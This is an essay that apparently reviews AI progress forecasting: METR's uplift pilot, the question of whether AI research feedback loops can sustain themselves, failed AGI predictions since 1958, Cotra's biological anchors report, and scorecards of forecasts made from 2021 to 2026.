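METR's newest design avoids the selection problem by giving everyone the same task and letting everyone use AI. In its pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (30 November 2026), participants had eight hours of working time to speed up a program for training AI. METR randomly assigned them to use either Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, or Claude Fable 5, released in June. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what those with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so the newer model made them 1.8 times as fast.

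The pilot compares two models, so it doesn't measure how much either helps compared with working without AI. If Opus 4.6 gave an uplift of 1.5 on this task, Fable 5 would give 2.7. For Fable 5 to give an uplift of 10, Opus 4.6 would have had to give 5.5. The task is also scored by the program's running time, and AI is better suited to work with a clear score than to deciding what to research. But a 1.8-fold gain in four months is good evidence that uplift on such work is growing quickly.

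### Waiting for experiments to finish

Researchers with an enormous uplift still have to wait for their experiments to run. Suppose an experiment takes five days, two for people to prepare and analyse it and three to run on the company's chips. A tenfold uplift cuts the human work to 0.2 days, so the experiment takes 3.2 days and research goes 1.6 times as fast. An infinite uplift would make it only 1.7 times as fast.

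Cotra's formula gives a larger speed-up. Under it, ten times the labour makes algorithms improve about 3.2 times as fast (√10), because extra labour can partly replace computing power. Researchers could run smaller experiments, choose them more carefully or catch errors before a long run starts. The two calculations rest on different assumptions about how much computing power researchers can save this way.

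METR's estimate is harder to explain if computing power matters more than Cotra assumes. If the exponent on labour in the formula is 0.3 instead of 0.5, the uplift needed for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast rises from about six to 21. Hardly anyone claims an uplift that high. So someone who thinks computing power is a severe bottleneck should also suspect that AI caused less of Anthropic's acceleration than METR guesses, or that the acceleration is smaller than it looks.

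Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. This counts against the strictest version of the argument, but Anthropic removed METR's details about bottlenecks, so nobody else can check the finding. A shortage of computing power could also come later. If computing power grows by only 50% a year from around 2028, AI will have to make up for slower growth in experiments as well as in training.

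### Is the loop strong enough to sustain itself?

A company can double its pace of research without starting an intelligence explosion. If ideas get harder to find faster than AI gets better at finding them, research will slow down again. In September 2026, before METR's assessment, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026) estimated that the feedback loop would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself. METR's findings have weakened Naam's argument that progress showed no sign of accelerating. Naam's other arguments still hold, including that AI at OpenAI can reliably handle only short tasks and that the cost of each advance is growing.

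In *Does it really matter if there's an intelligence explosion?*, Smith (2026) describes similar work by the economists Luis Garicano and Alex Imas. They accept that AI progress has accelerated, but find that each unit of progress has cost more than the last and that ideas in AI research are probably getting harder to find. Smith also notes that METR used Anthropic's internal index instead of the public ECI, so judging METR's assessment takes a lot of guesswork.

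The speed-up itself may also be smaller than it looks. Anthropic's progress was relatively slow for a while before late 2025, which would make the later acceleration look bigger than it was. Its benchmarks are increasingly saturated and mostly contain tasks with clear answers, so progress on open-ended research may not have sped up as much.

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel counters that AI research resembles mathematics. In both fields, people can check many answers, which lets AI practise thousands of times, and persistence and connecting ideas from different areas help a great deal. AI went from failing at four-digit addition to solving Navier–Stokes in about three years. The comparison works well for making a program run faster, because the result can be timed, but less well for deciding which abilities a new model should have, because no quick test exists.

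Cotra's last step suggests a way to quantify the disagreement. In the example where research effort used to double every year, sustaining the new pace takes three doublings of labour a year. AI's uplift therefore has to double every four months to keep progress from slowing down, and faster than that to speed it up. If the old pace needed effort to grow by only 50% a year, doubling every seven months would be enough to sustain the new one.

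The improvement from Opus 4.6 to Fable 5 in METR's pilot corresponds to a doubling about every five months, which falls between the two thresholds. One pilot task isn't enough to establish whether uplift is growing fast enough, but repeating it with each new model would show this. Until then, forecasters can keep their existing trends and add a third scenario in which doubling times shorten. After METR's assessment, that scenario deserves substantial weight, but not so much that the other two become negligible.

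## Learning from the forecasts of 1950 to 2020

People who doubt that AI will take over AI research in 2027 often argue that people have predicted human-level machines for 70 years and have always been wrong. Mitchell (2021) makes this argument carefully in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*. AI has gone through several "springs" of optimism and heavy investment, each followed by a "winter" of disappointment. Mitchell thinks this is partly because researchers understand so little about intelligence.

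The record of these forecasts is a good reason to spread a forecast over more years, but a much weaker reason to expect AGI to arrive late. The forecasts that were far too early came from a handful of people, and the most detailed forecast of the period, which Ajeya Cotra published in 2020, now looks too late.

### The famous early predictions

For Open Philanthropy, Muehlhauser (2016) tracked down the original sources of many early forecasts. An anonymous website, The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions (2026), also collects them.

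| Forecast | Due | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Herbert Simon and Allen Newell, 1958: "Within ten years a digital computer will be the world's chess champion" | 1968 | IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion in 1997 |
| Simon, usually dated 1965: machines "capable, within twenty years, of doing any work that a man can do" | 1985 | No machine could |
| I. J. Good, 1965: it is "more probable than not" that someone will build an "ultraintelligent machine" "within the twentieth century" | 2000 | Nobody did |
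| Marvin Minsky, 1967: within a generation "the problem of creating 'artificial intelligence' will be substantially solved" | About 1997 | It was not |
| Minsky, as quoted in *Life* magazine, 1970: "a machine with the general intelligence of an average human being" in three to eight years | 1973–1978 | Nobody built one, and Minsky denied having said it |

Computers took about four times as long to master chess as Simon and Newell expected. Some early researchers believed that a program that mastered chess would capture the core of human thought, but Deep Blue could only play chess.

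Muehlhauser traces Simon's second forecast to 1960, which would make it due in 1980, and doubts that it was about anything like AGI. In the same passage, Simon expected people to keep a comparative advantage in jobs such as operating earth-moving equipment and serving customers face to face. But people would have a comparative advantage in the jobs they are relatively best at even if machines could do every job. The passage therefore shows only that Simon did not expect mass unemployment, and his claim about what machines could do was still wrong.

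The *Life* quotation is poor evidence of what Minsky believed. Minsky wrote a long rebuttal at the time and later called the quotation "made up". The article misspelled the name of the robot it was about and called Alan Turing "Ronald". A researcher who had spent time with the journalist complained of imaginary quotes and demonstrations that never took place. The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions still lists the quotation as a failed forecast by Minsky.

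Good made several forecasts, which show how the predicted date moved. In 1959 Good guessed that a really useful artificial brain would take 20 years, give or take a factor of 1.5, which gives a range from about 1972 to 1989. By 1970 Good's guess for an ultraintelligent machine was 1994, give or take ten years. The central date had moved from 1979 to 1994 in 11 years.

### How common was the optimism?

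Muehlhauser concludes that hype about AI peaked between 1956 and 1973, but that people often exaggerate how much there was. Most early AI publications gave no date for the arrival of AGI. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, wrote in 1963 that machines smarter than people were "a long way in the future", if they ever came.

In a 1972 survey of 67 British and American computer scientists working in or near AI, 27% expected human-level AI within 20 years, 32% in 20 to 50 years and 42% in more than 50. The largest group was right, since by most definitions AGI had not arrived by 2022. According to AI Impacts' *Similarity Between Historical and Contemporary AI Predictions*, the survey's median answer of 50 years was the third longest when compared with ten surveys from 2005 or later, so ordinary researchers in 1972 were no more optimistic than their successors.

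The AI boom of the early 1980s was mostly about "expert systems", programs that companies bought to apply a specialist's rules to a narrow job such as configuring computer orders. Investors were disappointed, but few of them had been promised AGI. Muehlhauser found only three published forecasts of human-level AI by individuals between 1971 and 1992, and none had much to do with expert systems.

Muehlhauser guesses that a careful outsider in the 1960s who had spent under 15 hours on the subject, mostly talking to optimists, might have believed Simon and Minsky, but that someone who had spent over 40 hours would probably have done better and ended up closer to Shannon's view. He admits that this guess has the benefit of hindsight.

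### Always 20 years away

The best-known study of these forecasts is *How We're Predicting AI* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012). It used a database of 257 AI predictions, 95 of which gave a date for human-level AI, and reduced each of those 95 to a single year. A third of them put human-level AI 16 to 25 years after the prediction was made. That range is convenient for forecasters because it is near enough to make a prediction seem important but too distant to be checked soon.

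Armstrong and Sotala also tested the idea that forecasters expect AI to arrive just in time to save them from dying of old age. They found little evidence for this. Only 12 of 55 forecasts put its arrival within five years of the end of the forecaster's expected life.

It can be reasonable to keep forecasting that AGI is 20 years away. Suppose a forecaster thinks AGI has a constant 3.4% chance of arriving each year. The median is then 20 years away, because 0.966^20 ≈ 0.5. If ten years pass without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else, the median will still be 20 years away. But a forecaster who had followed AI closely for those ten years should have learned more than that, so the repeated 20-year forecasts suggest that many people were guessing.

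The study's most quoted finding, that experts and non-experts made indistinguishable forecasts, was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, noticed that the published data had no column for expertise. The 62 "expert" forecasts were those that relied on "expert authority", a label for the forecasting method rather than the forecaster's expertise. Ray Kurzweil, Good and the roboticist Hans Moravec each appeared in both groups. Armstrong and Sotala accepted the correction, and Armstrong re-sorted the forecasts by the forecaster's field.

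| Forecaster | AI in 10 to 25 years | AI in more than 75 years |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers working on AGI | 54% | 8% |
| Other AI researchers | 27% | 23% |
| Futurists | 47% | 20% |
| Everyone else | 13% | 50% |

AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset* describes a cleaned version of the data that omits duplicates and survey averages, leaving 65 forecasts instead of 95. Among those made since 2000, the median date was 2033 for AGI researchers and 2051 for other AI researchers, though both groups are small. People who expect AGI soon are more likely to choose to work on it, which could explain the gap even if neither group knows more about when AGI will arrive.

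People who volunteer a forecast in public also seem to give earlier dates than similar people who answer surveys. AI Impacts found that the survey medians were roughly a decade later.

Armstrong and Sotala's second argument for distrusting new forecasts was that they looked just like the 15 that had already failed. This argument is also flawed, because forecasts of nearer dates fail sooner. Suppose that in each of 1990, 2000 and 2010, one person forecast AI in 10 years, another in 20 and a third in 30. By 2012 three of the nine forecasts have failed, two made for 10 years ahead and one for 20. The failed forecasts average 13 years and the full set averages 20, even though each group made the same forecasts. Failed forecasts should therefore have a shorter average than the full set. If they don't, the newer forecasts must differ from the older ones.

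The cleaned data does support the popular view of the earliest forecasters. All six forecasts from before 1980 put AI less than 30 years away, and the median for the whole set was 30 years. If the six had come from the same distribution as the rest, the chance of all of them falling below the median would be 1.6% (0.5^6).

### Dates drawn from hardware

Another group of forecasters extrapolated the growth of computing power, which had been exponential for decades. They estimated the computing power of the human brain and calculated when computers would match it.

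| Forecaster | Forecast | Date | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moravec, 1988 | Computers "with humanlike abilities" | About 2010 | Passed without them |
| Nick Bostrom, 1998 | Superhuman AI | By 2033 | Open |
| Kurzweil, 1999 | A $1,000 computer roughly matches the brain's computing power | 2019 | Passed, and the answer depends on the estimate for the brain |
| Kurzweil | A computer passes the Turing test | By 2029 | Open, and depends on how strict the test is |
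| Shane Legg, co-founder of DeepMind, 2011 | 50% chance of human-level AI | By 2028 | Open |

The Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions attributes to Kurzweil the prediction that computers would routinely pass the Turing test by 2019. But Armstrong and Sotala quote Kurzweil calling 2029 a "key (and consistent)" prediction, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier date.

Moravec's hardware trend held, but humanlike ability did not arrive with the hardware. Armstrong and Sotala warn that arguments from hardware work only if AI needs no new insights, and that forecasters often don't show that this is true. These arguments also left out the computation needed for training. A computer as powerful as a brain is of little use until someone has trained a program to run on it, and training takes far more computation than running the trained program for a second or a day.

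### How biological anchors produced a date near 2050

Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, put training at the centre of the calculation. TAI is transformative AI, which changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. This is a different event from AGI, though most readers have treated the two as close. Astral Codex Ten's *Biological Anchors* sets out the first steps of the method:

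1. Estimate how much computation a human brain does.
2. Estimate how much it would take, with the methods of 2020, to train a neural network that does as much.
3. Lower that requirement each year to allow for better algorithms.
4. Estimate how much computation a developer could afford each year, given falling prices and rising budgets.
5. Find the year in which the affordable amount reaches the requirement.

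The approach assumes that some amount of computing power would have been enough to train AGI with the ideas of 2020, as Open Philanthropy states in Tom Davidson's later report on the same framework. If R is that amount and C is the amount used for the largest training run in 2020, the wait in years is

log(R / C) / log(s × h × a)

where s, h and a are the yearly growth factors for spending, for computation per dollar and for the efficiency of algorithms.

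Nobody knew R, so Cotra estimated it from several weighted "anchors". One was the computation done by all animal brains during evolution. Others started from a single human brain, and each assumed a different length, from seconds to years, for the tasks the AI would have to learn from. Critics attacked these anchors more than anything else in the report.

*What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Scott Alexander's February 2026 retrospective on Astral Codex Ten, explains that the choice of anchors mattered little because the highest and lowest roughly cancel, so keeping only the most plausible one hardly changes the result. The compute requirement, R, was also about a trillion times (12 factors of ten) greater than the compute used for GPT-3. If effective compute grows 3.6-fold a year, a tenfold error in R moves the date by less than two years.

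### The input that was most wrong

According to Astral Codex Ten, John Crox compared the inputs to Cotra's report in 2025 with data that Epoch AI had collected since its publication. Cotra had been close on spending and the price of computation, and so had more or less predicted the boom in data centres. She had not accounted for companies training each model for longer. Her largest error was in the efficiency of algorithms, which she assumed would improve by about 30% a year but which improved by about 200%.

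A simplified version of the calculation shows how much this matters. It starts in 2020 with a trillionfold gap and keeps growth constant.

| Assumption | Yearly growth in effective compute | Years to close the gap | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| Growth as expected | 3.6-fold | 22 | 2042 |
| The same, with algorithms improving 200% a year | 8.3-fold | 13 | 2033 |
| All growth rates corrected | 10.7-fold | 12 | 2032 |

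Cotra's own median was later than 2042 because the full model assumed that spending would eventually slow down. In this version, correcting only the assumption about algorithms moves the date by nine years, and correcting all the others moves it by just one more.

The error started with a shortage of data. Cotra relied mainly on one paper, which compared six image-recognition models from 2012 to 2019 and found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 16 months, an improvement of 68% a year. Cotra lowered this figure, suspecting that progress would be slower on a harder and less well-defined goal, but later research found that algorithms improve much faster on hard tasks because more is left to improve. Using the paper's figure without adjustment would have moved the date in the table only to 2038, so most of the error came from the paper.

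Cotra had acknowledged that algorithmic progress, the weak point of her report, was the component she had "spent the least time thinking about". The blogger Nostalgebraist, an early critic of the report, complained that she had spent her time on the wrong things.

Correcting the full models is harder. Davidson's 2023 version added AI that speeds up AI research, which brought the median forward from 2053 to 2043. When Crox put newer figures into that version, the date moved to about 2030. Only about half of this second shift came from the growth rates. The rest came from a new estimate of how much AI research existing systems could already automate. Alexander writes that correcting algorithmic progress alone would have brought the original forecast very close to today's estimates, but this claim may be too generous.

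Forecasters still disagree about the rate of algorithmic progress, so someone who built the same forecasting model today could get this input wrong again. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) quotes three estimates that the computation needed for a given level of performance halves every six to eight months, a three- to fourfold improvement each year. But MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) finds that the computation needed to match an existing model falls 16- to 60-fold each year. The estimates may differ partly because they measure different things, since copying a known result can be easier than reaching it first.

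### What the retrospective concludes

Alexander's main lesson is that one badly estimated input can spoil a model that gets nearly everything else right. Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, had pointed out a related weakness, that Cotra treated inputs such as algorithmic progress as single numbers instead of ranges, which made the model's range of likely dates too narrow. The model gave less than a 10% chance to dates as early as those that many forecasters now consider most likely.

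In the simplified calculation, yearly improvements of 30%, 68% and 200% give dates of 2042, 2038 and 2033. A forecaster who gave the three rates equal weight would have put a third of the probability on a date that looked nearly impossible under the single number.

A reader commenting on the Astral Codex Ten retrospective suggested that 2050 was perhaps the earliest date that sounded respectable, and that Cotra would have adjusted something else if the estimate of algorithmic progress had been higher. Alexander replied that only one suitable study existed at the time, which left little choice about that estimate. The reader pointed out that Cotra moved the median to 2040 in 2022 by changing several other inputs, so those could have been adjusted. Neither can prove the point, but modelers can reduce the suspicion by settling on their inputs before seeing the date the model produces.

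The forecast of 2050 could still prove right, since 2050 is 24 years away. Alexander judges it against current opinion, which could also be wrong. The figure for algorithmic progress can be checked, because researchers have since measured that progress. Karnofsky, in *“Biological anchors” is about bounding, not pinpointing, AI timelines*, had argued that the method was better at setting limits on the date than at pinpointing it. The forecast has held up better as a rough date by which AI would probably have arrived.

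Alexander is hardest on critics who noticed that the model's forecast was uncertain and concluded that there was nothing to worry about. An uncertain forecast can be too late as easily as too early, and this one was probably too late.

### How much weight the record can bear

If a technology takes a long time to arrive, some people will predict it too early. Someone in 1970 who expected AGI in 2030 would have expected all forecasts of an earlier date to fail, and so would someone who expected it in 2130. The failed forecasts of Simon, Minsky and Moravec therefore fit both views equally well and give no reason to prefer the later date.

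The failed forecasts show that confident experts can be badly wrong, which is a reason to give their opinions less weight. Suppose a researcher gives AGI a 60% chance of arriving by 2030, and a reader would have said 10% before hearing this. If the reader thinks the researcher's estimate is equally likely to be sound or worthless, the sensible figure is 35%, halfway between the two, which is much lower than the researcher's estimate but still well above 10%.

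It is harder to know whether a forecast will be too early or too late. In a talk on the 2012 study, Armstrong contrasted the optimism of the 1956 Dartmouth conference, where researchers hoped to get near AGI with a few months' work, with the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus's claim nine years later that AI had almost reached its limit. Muehlhauser thinks Dreyfus was largely right about the methods of the 1960s, but researchers later developed others. Cotra's report and most of the surveys and tournaments held since 2021 probably gave dates that were too late. Adding 10 or 20 years to every forecast because Simon's was too early would have made all of these forecasts worse.

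The record is most useful when someone can point to a fault that a current forecast shares with an old one. Anyone who concludes from AI's success in mathematics that it will soon do all other work is repeating the mistake people made about chess, unless they can say why mathematics is different. Forecasts of METR's time horizon have an advantage over Simon's, because forecasters can check them within a year instead of waiting 20. Armstrong and Sotala note that experts judge best when they quickly find out whether they were right. But nobody has yet had such feedback on using a time horizon to predict when AGI will arrive.

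## Scoring the forecasts of 2021 to 2026

Nobody can check a forecast of AGI yet, but since 2021 several groups have collected forecasts about AI that came due within a few years. Most forecasters expected AI test scores and AI companies' revenue to grow more slowly than they did. They were about right that AI would have little effect on the wider economy by now. Some company leaders, however, predicted large changes too early.

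### Three ways to score a forecast

The Brier score measures how accurate a probability was. If p is the probability and o is the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it doesn't), the score is

(p − o)²

A perfect forecast scores 0 and the worst possible one scores 1. A forecast of 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. Here is how the score works for two 2022 forecasts of whether AI would win Olympiad gold by 2025, which it did.

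| Forecast | Score, since it happened | Score if it had not happened |
|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters, 2.3% | 0.955 | 0.001 |
| Subject experts, 8.6% | 0.835 | 0.007 |

The experts did better, but if the AI systems had lost a single point, the superforecasters would have. Scorers therefore average over many questions.

The Brier score rewards people for stating what they really believe. If an event has a true chance of q and a forecaster states p, the expected score is

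q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²

which is lowest when p equals q. For an event with a 30% chance, saying 30% gives an expected score of 0.21, while rounding down to zero gives 0.30.

Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match how often the events happen. If a forecaster is well calibrated, about 70% of the events they call 70% likely happen, and about 90% of results fall inside their 90% intervals. A forecaster can be well calibrated but not very useful, for instance by giving every question the same probability, equal to the long-run average rate at which such events happen.

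Neither method suits a scenario, which describes a single path. The best-known scenario is *AI 2027* (2025), a detailed story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues about how AI might develop up to the end of 2027. They grade it by pace, which is the speed of real events divided by their speed in the story. In the story, the leading company's valuation reached $500 billion about two months after publication. OpenAI's took about six months, so the pace on that measure was roughly one third.

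### Test scores in 2022 and 2023

In mid-2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning professor at Berkeley, paid for a contest on the forecasting platform Hypermind. The two most important questions were about MATH, a set of problems from contests for strong high-school students, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in many subjects. Planned Obsolescence, a newsletter about AI, reviewed the results in 2023.

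| Test | Best score in 2021 | Forecast for June 2022 | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 7% | 13% | 50% |
| MMLU | 44% | 57% | 68% |

Forecasters had thought a MATH score above 20% extremely unlikely. In log-odds, the MATH score rose nearly four times as much as they expected, and the MMLU score about twice as much. But AI improved a little less than they expected at recognising images altered to fool it.

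Steinhardt had expected even less progress on MATH than the forecasters did, so he made his own forecasts the following year. In *AI forecasting two years in*, Steinhardt (2023) reports that the June 2023 results were at the 41st percentile of his forecast for MATH and the 66th for MMLU, both close to the middle. The Metaculus forecasts were about as accurate. Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU were again much too low, with a median of 72.5% at one point, compared with GPT-4's score of 86.4%. Steinhardt had pointed out at the time that combining two existing techniques would probably already give 74.2%.

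Steinhardt also checked the reasoning behind the forecasts. The MATH forecast had not accounted for larger models usually training on more data, which raises scores, or for the possibility that the next record-holding model might get less extra training on mathematics than the last one, which lowers them. These omissions biased the forecast in opposite directions, so the final number was better than the reasoning behind it.

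Two good results are not much of a record, but Steinhardt sensibly concludes that experts did better when they had to write down probabilities and had a small reward for being right. Their predictions in 2021 had mostly come from hallway conversations.

### The same milestones, six years apart

The AI Impacts surveys asked researchers about AGI and about milestones such as school essays, laundry and the video game Angry Birds. The 2016 and 2022 surveys used the same 32 milestones with the same wording. Scott Alexander graded both surveys in *Through a Glass Darkly* (2023).

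| By mid-2023 | 2016 survey | 2022 survey |
|---|---|---|
| Milestones AI reached before the median date | 6 | 9 |
| Milestones AI reached late, or had not reached by the median date | 6 | 0 |
| Milestones outside the researchers' 90% interval | 1 | 8 |

Researchers in 2016 forecast remarkably well. They expected AI to write a decent school history essay in 2023, and it did. But according to Planned Obsolescence, they overestimated how fast AI would progress in games and robotics and underestimated how fast it would progress in language and programming.

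The score of nine to nil for 2022 is a little unfair, because every median date in that survey was 2024 or later, so no milestone could have been late by mid-2023. The last row of the table is a better test. Researchers gave each of its eight milestones less than a 10% chance of being reached so soon. If they had been well calibrated, AI should have reached at most about three of the 32 milestones before the start of their intervals.

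AI had reached some of the milestones before the 2022 survey began. A program beat top professionals at poker in 2019, but the median researcher in 2022 expected this to happen in 2027. About three months after the survey, ChatGPT reached five more milestones that the researchers had expected to take four to ten years.

Alexander suspects that people choose a delay that sounds reasonable instead of working out a date. Between 2016 and 2022, the predicted date for the median milestone moved three years later, about half as far as it would have if everyone had repeated the same delay. Someone who always answers "seven years" would be right in 2016 about an event in 2023, but six years too late if asked again in 2022. So the accuracy of the 2016 survey may have been partly luck.

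That survey also looks less accurate now than it did in 2023. Its median date for AI proving theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal was 2066. The median in the 2022 survey was 2037, still more than ten years too late.

### Slow on AI, fast on climate technology

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament of 2022 brought together 169 subject experts and superforecasters and asked them to persuade each other. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that resolved first. On three AI tests and the International Mathematical Olympiad, the experts had given the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%.

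The participants were less cautious about other technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to be much cheaper by 2024 than it was, and machines to remove far more carbon dioxide from the air than they did.

| Question for 2024 | Superforecasters | Experts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a kilogram of green hydrogen | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured from the air, million tonnes a year | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

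The experts were more optimistic than the superforecasters in both fields, which made their forecasts more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The experts' better results on AI could therefore come from optimism about their field as much as from knowledge of it.

Both groups easily beat educated members of the public. But the typical participant did not beat a simple rule that extended the current trend, or even one that assumed no change. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate, but it still did not beat the trend rule. The simple rules did well partly because many questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities.

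One of the tournament's forecasts for 2030 already looks badly wrong. Planned Obsolescence reports that both groups expected the most expensive training run of that year to cost about $100–180 million. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together were earning more than that every day. The experts had started with a much higher figure and lowered it after discussion.

### Forecasts by enthusiasts for 2025

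The 421 people in the AI 2025 survey expected much faster progress than most forecasters did. Half of them thought AI would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030. Epoch AI compared the survey's median forecasts for the end of 2025 with the actual results.

| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks, where 1 is a human expert's result) | 1.1 | 1.13 |
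| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name technology as the country's main problem | 2% | about 0.6% |

The group's forecasts of test scores were not consistently too low. They were almost exactly right for FrontierMath and RE-Bench. In log-odds, they were about 1.0 too low for Cybench (forecast 62%, result 82%), 0.6 too low for OSWorld and 0.5 too high for SWE-bench Verified (forecast 88%, result 81%). Some forecasters had guessed low on Cybench because they expected companies to avoid publishing results that made their models look dangerous.

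Forecasters in the survey also estimated the probability that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. The median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for the ability to act without human control, and 30% for chemical, biological and similar weapons. OpenAI raised all three ratings. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% each time. Most of the error came from the weapons question, where forecasters had doubted that AI could give much help to people with only basic training.

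Revenue was the biggest surprise. The survey gave forecasters a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which was partly out of date, as the true figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many then assumed that revenue would grow two- to threefold a year. Even tripling the correct figure would have produced too low a forecast, $19.2 billion, because revenue grew 4.8-fold.

People who expected human-level AI by 2030 forecast higher test scores than others did, but the two groups were about equally accurate. Someone can expect high scores and still think AGI is far away if they doubt that the tests measure what matters.

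### The LEAP panel in 2026

LEAP surveys its panel monthly (*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, 2025), so its results can show whether forecasters correct their mistakes. In spring 2026 the panel still underestimated how quickly METR's time horizon would grow. When a new survey opened on 20 April, the longest time horizon at 80% success was 1.5 hours. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of the year, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview, according to the Forecasting Research Institute.

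Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in a little over eight months means doubling about every seven months, which was METR's long-run pace. At the recent pace of doubling about every four months, the forecast would have been over six hours. Todd, a panel member, predicted six hours, which seemed on track in October.

Medians also hide a lot of disagreement on this panel. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* reports that when experts estimated the chance of AI solving a Millennium problem by 2040, a quarter of them said about 81% or more and another quarter said about 30% or less. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected AI to score at least 60% on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, the competitive programming test, by 2030. Scores on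 the test had already reached 53% by the end of 2025, so even these forecasters may have underestimated the pace of progress.

### Grading AI 2027

In the scenario *AI 2027*, AI takes over coding at its developer early in 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the predicted pace (*Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, 2026). In July 2026, with more data, they raised this to about 75%.

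| Measure | Prediction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified, mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's annualised revenue, end of 2025 | $18 billion | about $20 billion |
| A $500 billion valuation | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| METR's 80% time horizon | Depends on which curve counts | 0.66 or 1.04 times the predicted pace |

The time horizon has two grades because the originally published graph contained an error. Progress was slower than the curve on that graph, but about on pace with the curve the model should have produced. The overall figure depends on the averaging method. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged over categories of prediction, which gave 65% in February. Averaging over individual predictions would have given 75%, but they think that is a worse guide.

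The scenario came out in April 2025, 21 months before the start of 2027 and 33 months before the end of that year. At 65% of the scenario's pace, those periods become 32 months (21 / 0.65) and 51 months. Events it placed at the start of 2027 would then happen in December 2027, and those it placed at the end of 2027 would happen in mid-2029. At 75%, the dates would be about August 2027 and the end of 2028. In February the authors expected somewhat later dates, mid-2028 to mid-2030, because they thought growth in computing power and staff would slow down.

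*AI 2027* is set around the single year its authors considered most likely, but their median forecasts were later. Anyone who writes a scenario around the most likely date should expect reality to be slower more often than faster, so a slower pace than the scenario's does not make the authors' forecasts wrong.

Some of the grades have already changed. In February the authors judged that AI was speeding up AI research less than the scenario predicted, partly because they had lowered their estimate of how much it helped in early 2025. By April, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) had written in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* that AI agents were improving at coding faster than they had expected. After METR's assessment of Anthropic in November, Lifland and colleagues judged that the speed-up from AI was five months ahead of the scenario. That conclusion depends on METR's uncertain figure, and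 the authors are grading their own predictions. But they published the predictions and grades in a spreadsheet, so critics can redo the calculations.

### Who came closest

In October 2026 Todd compared 18 months of forecasts. By his account, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI researchers did better but still underestimated it. Company leaders were slightly too optimistic, and what they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

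Todd included his own forecasts on the LEAP panel. Three results fell inside his intervals, and the other two showed much faster progress than he had predicted. He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts, with actual progress at 70–90% of the pace it predicted.

The comparison is informal because Todd chose which forecasts to include and nobody has scored all four groups on the same questions. It also covers mostly test scores and revenue, where optimists did best. By spring 2026, superforecasters' median date for AI that succeeds at 80% of eight-hour tasks on METR's test was 2028, two years earlier than the experts', so superforecasters may not always be the group that expects the slowest progress.

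It is unclear how the rule about company leaders applies to longer forecasts, because six-month predictions are consistent with two patterns. If delays grow in proportion to the length of the forecast, something a leader expects in two years will take between two and six. If leaders are up to a year late regardless of the forecast's length, it will take two to three.

### Predictions that came too early

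Some well-known predictions by company leaders have already missed their dates. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had settled five predictions by September 2026 and counted only one as correct, the one about the Olympiad gold medal. Heads of AI companies made three of the four incorrect predictions.

| Prediction | Due | How it looks in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
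| Elon Musk, March 2024: AI will probably be smarter than any single human | 2025 | By most definitions it still is not |
| Sam Altman of OpenAI, January 2025: the first AI agents may "join the workforce" and change what companies produce | 2025 | Began in software in 2025, and spread in 2026 |
| Dario Amodei of Anthropic, March 2025: AI will write 90% of code in three to six months | September 2025 | Wrong for software in general, but closer to right inside Anthropic |

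Musk's forecast that AI would be "smarter than any single human" by the end of 2025 is the clearest miss. AI could beat most people at many tests by then, but the forecast implied that no person would be better at anything important, which was untrue.

Altman wrote only that agents "may" join the workforce in 2025. Agents for everyday chores, such as booking a trip, arrived that year, but Lifland and Kokotajlo note that few people used them. Coding agents did much better. In September 2025 Anthropic's Claude Code was bringing in over $500 million a year after growing more than tenfold in three months, and by spring 2026 the figure was over $2.5 billion. Whether the prediction came true depends on how much of the workforce it was meant to cover.

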